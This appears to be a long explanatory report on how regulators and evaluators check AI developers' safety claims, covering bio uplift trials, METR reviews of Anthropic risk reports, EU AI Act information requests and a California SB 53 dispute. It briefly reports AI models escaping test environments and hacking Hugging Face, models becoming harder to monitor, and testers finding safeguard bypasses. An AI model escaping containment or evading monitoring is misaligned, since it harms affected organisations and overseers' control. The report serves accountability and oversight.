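The gap between what safety tests measure and the harm they are meant to predict is clearest in biology, because researchers have measured both what models know and what people can do with them. Developers mostly use knowledge tests. xAI listed several in its framework, including multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge and an exercise in finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

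The list also included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. When Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access.

A knowledge test has the same weakness as a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, because the score may change without a change in the outcome that matters. To carry out a task, a person also needs steady hands, equipment, patience and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, which compare how well people do with a model against how well others do with only the internet.

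| Study | What people or models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | A model and human experts answered practical questions. | Model 43.8%, experts 22.1% |
| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | People wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. | Average score 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% with the internet only |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Novices did biology tasks on a computer. | About four times as accurate with AI models |
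| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026 | Novices did practical work in a laboratory. | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI models, 6.6% with the internet only |

The benefit was large in written and on-screen tasks but did not appear in the main result of the laboratory trial. That trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. The difference in the main result, 5.2 versus 6.6 percent, could easily have been due to chance.

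The models may still have helped. The two percentages represent only nine people in total, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on how many people finished. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent). A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

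The volunteers also used models from mid-2025, so the result does not cover later models. In October 2026 Amodei wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards partly because it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". He gave no figures there. An overseer would want to know whether the trials involved written plans or laboratory work, because the table shows that the two can produce very different results.

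A developer can also avoid the question of what a model can do by measuring how often it refuses. xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The refusal rate matters for misuse because a model that refuses to help does less harm. But if a model answers 5 percent of such questions, independently of one another, someone who asks 14 has about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^14 is 51 percent). To infer from this test how a model will respond to real users, a developer must also assume that they ask questions like those in the test and don't find wording that gets past the refusals.

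### What developers changed

Some developers stopped claiming that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out such abilities. In July, OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. When test results are uncertain, this is sounder than declaring the model safe, because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than an unprotected release.

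The overseer then needs to know whether the safeguards work and whether they cover everyone who can use the model. Anthropic used AI filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company itself found a gap in their coverage and disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had that access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A test could have accurately shown that the filters blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests without measuring whether the filters ran for these users.

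Anthropic also began to set out its reasoning as an argument that others could challenge. The misalignment section of its August 2026 report, which deals with models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Another is that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The section gives evidence for each claim and lists the limitations separately. This answers much of Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations, although a clearly stated argument can still be weak.

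### A survey of sixteen employees

METR had tested an earlier argument of this kind. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI could speed up dangerous research, including research on AI itself, so much that people can't respond in time. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that those tests could no longer rule anything out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

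METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines the survey's wording. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

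Other details of the survey also pushed respondents toward the same answer. The survey opened by explaining that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", wording that suggests an answer.

Five of the 16 employees nevertheless chose an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, but not the 11 who had given the reassuring answer. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Checking only the worrying answers leaves any mistakes in the reassuring ones uncorrected. It is still sensible to check a surprising answer, because the respondent may well have misread the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the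 follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's original review said Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

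The argument needed more than an accurate count. The table sets out what else had to be true, with METR's response.

| Linking assumption | METR's response |
|---|---|
| Employees can judge what the model could do. | It doubted this, having run trials of how AI affects programmers' work. |
| A chance below 50 percent means a very low risk. | The answers were compatible with any chance from 0 to 50 percent. |
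| AI research will become automatable before other dangerous fields. | This is probably right, but Anthropic should argue for it with evidence. |
| Only full automation is dangerous. | AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction. |

METR had experimental evidence for its doubt about employees' judgment. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

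METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. The review therefore rates separately whether a claim is true and whether the evidence supports it. An overseer who combines the two ratings may accept a bad method because it happened to give the right answer, and the developer may then use that method on a stronger model. Neither Anthropic's claim nor METR's agreement covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

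METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "less than 1 percent". It also suggested tracking the actual pace of AI research. One limit of the review was that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it did not do so or remove anything.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

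Those reasons matter because limited ability protects less as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

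The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto but removed nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method, but not in the reviewers' conclusions.

By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had agreed to give METR closer access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

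METR used greater access for a new study of automated research, and the results bear directly on its earlier objection that AI could speed up research without fully automating it. According to the summary of METR's findings in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), by November Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then.

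Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible and much like the reason managers say little about their products on earnings calls. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgment in choosing among them.

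### How often the evidence supports the claim

These cases involve a few large companies. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examines a wider sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule used a three-point scale to rate how well the documents supported each claim.

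| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the weakest support, and more of them were unsubstantiated than well supported. An unsupported claim may still be true, as METR thought Anthropic's was, so these figures don't show how many models were unsafe. They also don't describe the leading developers' long safety reports in particular, because anyone, including a student with a small experimental model, can post a model card on Hugging Face.

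In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for how developers report biological and chemical tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, developers should report what a test measures and how it relates to a threat, how they elicited the model's best performance, how people did on the same test, and how the results led to their conclusion. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind reported its biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human comparison or an explanation of what result would have changed its conclusion.

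STREAM covers what a developer reports and does not set a minimum quality for the test. Even if Anthropic had fully described its staff survey, including the "<50% chance" option and the five follow-ups, the survey still could not have shown that the risk was very low. But a full description would have let any reader see the problem without the access METR had.

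## Information requests, follow-up questions and penalties for misleading answers

METR examined Anthropic's survey with the company's permission, which a regulator with legal powers doesn't need. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained such powers over AI developers on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information from any company that provides a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, and fine the company for a misleading reply.

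### What a formal request must contain

*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers already have to keep, and any other information it needs to check that they are complying. In each request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and name the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

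Stating the purpose of a request makes it easier to spot when a company has answered a different question. If the Commission writes that it wants to know whether outsiders could steal a model, a reply about the size of the company's security team clearly does not address that. The Commission also sets the deadline for each request, and a short deadline encourages a company to send whatever results it already has.

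Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. It also holds regular technical talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its "first tool of choice". It can use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Talks let both sides agree on what a term means before the company commits itself in writing. But Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them.

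A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for the answer, including anything misleading in it.

### The fine and the test behind the request

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

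The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it can penalize a careless substitution without proving that anyone meant to mislead it. A company that took proper care but made a mistake should avoid a fine. The Commission must also tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

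If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, because the developer could otherwise learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

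The same regulation lets the Commission reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A company therefore gains less from an answer that is just good enough to pass the first review.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler thought the requests were less simple than their title suggested. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, received extra questions.

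Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen didn't name the developers that received the safety questions, but said the Commission had left some out because it was already in close contact with them. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to answer.

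By October, the Commission was also asking about specific incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models during hacking tests. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

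*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had asked the two companies for more details. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions are much more specific than "Are your models under control?", but a company could still answer an easier version of each. The table gives hypothetical examples.

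| The Commission's question | An easier question | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents happened? | How many has the company found and classed as incidents? | Its search missed none, and its definition matches the Commission's. |
| Where did they affect the EU? | Which of the hacked organizations have their headquarters in the EU? | Organizations based elsewhere held no Europeans' data and ran no services for them. |
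| What has the company changed? | What new safety measures has it announced? | The measures are in use and would have prevented these incidents. |

The number of incidents can be hard to establish. Anthropic announced three, then found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. Companies may also disagree with the Commission about what counts. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. A company that counted only its formal reports could therefore give a lower number than the Commission was looking for.

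### What is known about the replies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, and the Commission is "currently assessing" their replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December. Outsiders don't know what the replies contain, so they can't judge whether the companies answered the questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January.

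The companies may also argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during testing. Lawyers raised this objection in October, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If a company openly disputes the Commission's authority, a court can decide whether it has that authority.

### Facebook's €110 million answer

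No company has yet been fined for a misleading answer under the AI Act, but the Commission has long been able to fine companies for misleading answers in merger reviews. When Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, the Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could match people's WhatsApp accounts to their Facebook accounts, because combining the data might strengthen Facebook's position in online advertising.

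Facebook replied that it would be unable to match the accounts reliably by automated means. It gave this answer in its merger filing and again in reply to a formal information request. The Commission approved the purchase that October.

In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information. Facebook said that its errors were not intentional. The Commission concluded that Facebook had been at least negligent, and took its cooperation into account when setting the fine.

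Facebook's answer was closer to a false statement than to a pure substitution, because the Commission found that the matching Facebook had described as unavailable was possible. But the word "reliable" could allow a substitution in such a case. A company might truthfully answer that it can't match every account without errors, when the regulator needs to know whether it can match enough accounts to make the data valuable. The rule covers misleading as well as incorrect information, so it can apply to an accurate answer that leaves the regulator with a false belief.

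American perjury law is narrower than a rule against misleading answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Switzerland. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an evasive answer is not perjury if it is literally true, and said that the questioner should have pressed him. Under the broader rule, the person who gives such a reply carries more of the risk.

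The fine did not undo the merger. In 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching turned out to be possible, and it had approved the purchase on that basis too. An overseer who can't verify an answer in time can likewise check whether the decision would change if the answer were wrong.

### California's law and GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow their own framework for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also bars them from making misleading statements about whether they have complied, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

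A dispute over this law began within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which meant the model might be able to automate serious hacking. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. It argued that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment, to catch a model that deceived its developers or sabotaged their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

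OpenAI had addressed the point in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant these safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

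The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised and about what the model could do.

| Question | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the framework require the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity? | Yes. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. | No, only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex lack long-range autonomy? | OpenAI can't prove that it did. A less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. | The model did not demonstrate it in proxy tests, and internal experts agreed. |

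The model's autonomy is irrelevant under the Midas Project's reading of the wording but decisive under OpenAI's, and the evidence about it was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. OpenAI's conclusion depends on the assumption that a model with dangerous autonomy would have shown it in those proxy tests.

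OpenAI had handled its uncertainty about hacking differently. It rated the model High because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. The same approach to autonomy might have led OpenAI to add the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI might reply that it had reason for concern about hacking because the model passed every threshold in its tests, and that it had seen no comparable warning about autonomy.

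OpenAI also disclosed that it had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, with a system that checked activity after the fact. It wrote that the system therefore did not provide the level of protection against harm needed for a formal report on internal safeguards.

If an overseer asked whether OpenAI had followed its framework, OpenAI would say yes and the Midas Project would say no, and both could be sincere. The overseer would learn more by asking which safeguards against misalignment were running on the release date, and what test result would have convinced OpenAI that the model had long-range autonomy, because neither question depends on how anyone interprets the framework.

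The dispute also exposes a weakness in SB 53. Companies are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they’re graded against", according to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It is harder to catch a company breaking a vague promise, so a state that enforces only published promises gives companies a reason to promise less.

The California Attorney General's Office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public couldn't tell whether it was pursuing the complaint. In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly put these safeguards in place.

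### Rewriting a vague request

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether thieves could steal an AI model, and writes to its developer:

> Describe how you protect your model weights.

Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains the kind of general description that this request is likely to produce. It lists access control, stronger infrastructure, limits on data leaving the company's systems, monitoring, and specialist security teams. OpenAI had good reason to leave out the details, since potential thieves can read a public document. But a developer that sent the same paragraph to an overseer would have done exactly what the overseer asked, and the overseer would still not know whether the protection works.

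The paragraph also refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", an earlier product. OpenAI may have reused the text from an older document, and the same controls may well protect both models, but an overseer would have to ask OpenAI whether they do.

A better request begins with the question that the overseer needs to answer:

> Could the attacker described below copy the complete weights of Model M out of your control before you stopped the transfer?
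>
> 1. Attacker: a criminal group that has the password and laptop of one of your engineers, and three months to act.
> 2. Systems: every place that holds a complete copy of the weights, including backups, research computers and outside cloud providers. List any system you leave out and explain why.
> 3. Test: the most recent exercise in which someone attempted such a theft. State who ran it, when, and what you did not allow them to do.
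> 4. Result: the number of attempts, how much data left your systems each time, and how long your staff took to notice and stop it.
> 5. Contrary evidence: any test, incident, audit or staff warning from the past two years that suggests the weights are less secure than your answer implies.
> 6. Documents: the full test report, the list of accounts that can read the weights, and the logs from the days of the test.
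>
> You may answer any item with "we do not know". If you do, state how you could find out and by when.

Each addition makes a particular substitution harder.

| Addition | Substitution that it blocks |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The developer shows that it can stop a stranger on the internet, who is much easier to stop than someone with an engineer's laptop. |
| Systems | The developer describes its best-protected data center and leaves out a copy on a research computer. |
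| Test | The developer cites a security policy or certificate in place of an attempted theft. |
| Result | The developer reports that it tests its defenses regularly, without revealing whether they held. |
| Contrary evidence | The developer reports its one successful defense and omits four failures. |
| Documents | The developer sends a summary that is more favorable than the test report. |
| "We do not know" | The developer fills a gap in its evidence with a general description of its security. |

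The result is especially useful because an accurate description can hide a simple weakness. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the developer's alarm sounds when any account sends more than 50 gigabytes out of the network in a day, the developer can truthfully write that it detects large transfers. But a thief who sends 50 gigabytes a day never triggers the alarm and has the whole model after 40 days, well within the three months in the request. A week-long test would reveal the problem only if its report included how much data got out.

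Regulators can reasonably ask a company for contrary evidence, even though it has little wish to incriminate itself, because developers sometimes publish such evidence without a legal demand. OpenAI reported in the same system card that hired testers had spent 1,375 hours trying to get around one of its safeguards against hacking requests, and had found six methods that worked on every example they were given. It also explained why it still considered the overall protection sufficient, and an overseer can assess that argument only because OpenAI disclosed the unfavorable result too.

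### Following up on the reply

Suppose the developer replies that testers using an engineer's laptop tried six times to copy a dummy file from the main data center and failed each time. It adds that nobody has tested the research computers and that it does not know what would happen there.

This reply is incomplete but honest, and the overseer can see what to ask next. The overseer could request a test of the research computers by a fixed date, or ask the developer to remove the weights from them in the meantime. It should also be careful about how much it infers from the six failures, since a thief with a 30 percent chance of success at each attempt would still fail all six about 12 percent of the time.

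If the developer had skipped the research computers, the overseer could resend the second item in its original wording and ask for only the part about those computers. Rewording the whole request would give the developer a new question to interpret. Persistence can matter as much as wording. Microsoft corrected its account of the stolen key after the Cyber Safety Review Board sent it repeated written questions.

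The overseer also needs to make it safe to admit ignorance. A developer that risks a fine for an "incomplete" answer may be afraid to write "we do not know" and write something else instead. The request could state that an honest admission of ignorance counts as a complete answer to that item. To stop the developer from claiming ignorance to avoid answering, the overseer can treat the unknown as a risk when it makes its decision.

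### The costs of asking this way

A detailed request takes a lot of work. The engineers who know most about a system's weaknesses may have to spend weeks documenting them instead of fixing them, and a small company may have only one or two such engineers. The overseer then has to read everything it receives. Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in a report for Agence Europe. It makes sense to save long requests for the few questions that could change a decision and use short ones for the rest.

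The reply can also be a security risk. A full answer about model weights would show a thief which defenses had failed, and a regulator that collected such answers from every leading developer would become an attractive target. The Commission's rules protect confidential information, but it might be safer for officials to read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices.

Penalties for misleading answers encourage companies to have lawyers draft more of their responses. An engineer might write "Nobody has stolen the weights." A lawyer might change this to "We are not aware of any theft of the weights," which is easier to defend because it covers only what the company knows. The lawyer's version may also be more honest, since the company can't be certain. The overseer can learn more by asking what the company did to look for a theft.

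Precise questions can also produce narrow, literal answers. The redrafted request asks about copying the complete weights, so a developer could answer every item truthfully without mentioning that a thief could train an imitation on the model's outputs. Listing every possible attack would make the request endless, so a practical compromise is to end with an open question, such as "What else do you know that could change our conclusion?" Alone, this question would be as vague as the original request, but here it follows six items that the developer can't avoid. A developer that left out something important would also risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

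That risk deters a company only if it thinks it might be caught. The Commission discovered the problem with Facebook's answer two years later, after WhatsApp announced its new policy. A company that never used the disputed ability in public might have escaped notice for much longer. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know when a reply leaves out a system or a failed test. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding rules rely on developers' statements about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those statements, including the results of model evaluations.

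## The expertise overseers need, and cases where they asked the easier question themselves

An overseer with the legal power to demand any document still has to know which one to demand. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had ample power over the investment manager Bernard Madoff. He told clients he was trading shares and options for them, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Kotz (2009), the agency's inspector general, said in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 that should have made it ask whether Madoff was trading at all. It opened three examinations and two investigations but never properly looked for a Ponzi scheme before Madoff confessed in December 2008.

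### The fraud they knew how to find

In 2004 and 2005, two SEC teams examined Madoff's firm. One was following up a hedge fund manager's doubts that Madoff traded options in the volume he claimed. Hedgeweek reports that a supervisor and a senior examiner acknowledged this complaint could point to a Ponzi scheme. Yet both teams concentrated on front-running, which is trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from the price change it will cause. One team's supervisor explained that "that was the area of expertise for my crew", according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*.

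Front-running was a reasonable suspicion because Madoff also ran a large business that handled other people's orders. To test for it, examiners compare the times of a firm's trades with the times of its customers' orders. But this comparison doesn't check whether the trades took place. If Madoff had bought nothing for his clients, the examiners could correctly find no front-running and still miss the fraud.

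The SEC had made a similar switch in 1992, when it suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme. It made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but it didn't investigate Madoff, who had been investing all that money. Kotz points out that Madoff could have funded the repayments with other clients' money, which is how a Ponzi scheme works.

The SEC received the most detailed complaint about Madoff, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", in October 2005. It listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The enforcement staff spent most of their investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. He had to register in 2006, and the fraud continued for two more years.

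### The records that would have settled it

A fraudster's own account statements are easier for him to forge than the records of the institutions that hold shares and process trades. The inspector general's outside experts said the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to check trades with an independent third party, which SEC staff came close to doing five times.

| Inquiry | Outside record | What the staff did |
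|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Holdings at the Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper for US securities | Obtained the records from Madoff instead of from the company |
| First of the 2004–2005 examinations | Trading data held by the brokers' self-regulatory body, NASD | Drafted a letter but never sent it |
| Second of those examinations | Activity at the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that there was none in the period, but did not follow up |
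| Investigation opened in 2006 | Madoff's options positions on one date, from NASD | Learned that there were none, but did not follow up |
| The same investigation | Confirmation from the European firms supposedly on the other side of his trades | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

The examiners said they hadn't sent the first NASD letter because the data would take too long to review. That reason can't explain why staff ignored two short replies they already had. Either reply could have had an innocent explanation, such as trades made through another firm, but the obvious next step was to contact that firm.

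According to the SEC (2009), the outside experts later repeated parts of the Madoff examinations and showed that independent trading data would have exposed the fraud. The experts knew what they were looking for, but several private firms with no power to compel information had already decided not to invest with Madoff after noticing the same warning signs.

The SEC's work even helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them the agency had examined his business. The examiners had answered a narrow question about front-running, but investors took the result to mean their money was safe.

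### Asking advisers to set aside a failed trial

The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 is a harder case, because many people involved knew the subject well and disagreed in good faith. The drug removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with the disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two identically designed trials, Studies 301 and 302, and stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail.

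Data collected up to that point then showed mixed results. On an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning, patients on the high dose in Study 302 declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo. In Study 301, the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group. These results appear in the minutes of an internal FDA meeting, published in the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022).

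In November 2020, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts for advice on aducanumab. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports the votes.

| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
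| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can Study 302 serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The first question was easier than the one the FDA had to decide. In an invented example, a drug that works succeeds in 80 percent of trials like these, and a useless drug succeeds by luck in 2.5 percent. One success is 32 times as likely if the drug works as if it's useless (0.80 ÷ 0.025). One success and one failure are only about 6.6 times as likely ((0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.025 × 0.975)). Setting the failure aside therefore makes the evidence look almost five times as strong as it is. But even the full evidence favors the drug somewhat in this example, so a split result doesn't show that a drug is useless.

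The FDA's neurology reviewers thought Study 301 had failed because fewer of its patients with a gene linked to a side effect received the full course at the highest dose than in the other trial. Biogen had started these carriers on a lower dose and raised it only partway through the trials, and Study 301 had enrolled its patients earlier. The agency's statisticians tested this explanation by looking at patients without the gene, who had been on the high dose all along. Those patients should have benefited more than the carriers, but in both trials they generally benefited less.

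### From slowing decline to removing plaque

At the November meeting, Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, said that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The agency's 2018 guidance had stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for such a surrogate. On 7 April 2021, an internal council of senior staff gave unfavorable feedback on a standard approval. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead. It approved aducanumab on 7 June because the drug reduced plaque. This timeline comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees.

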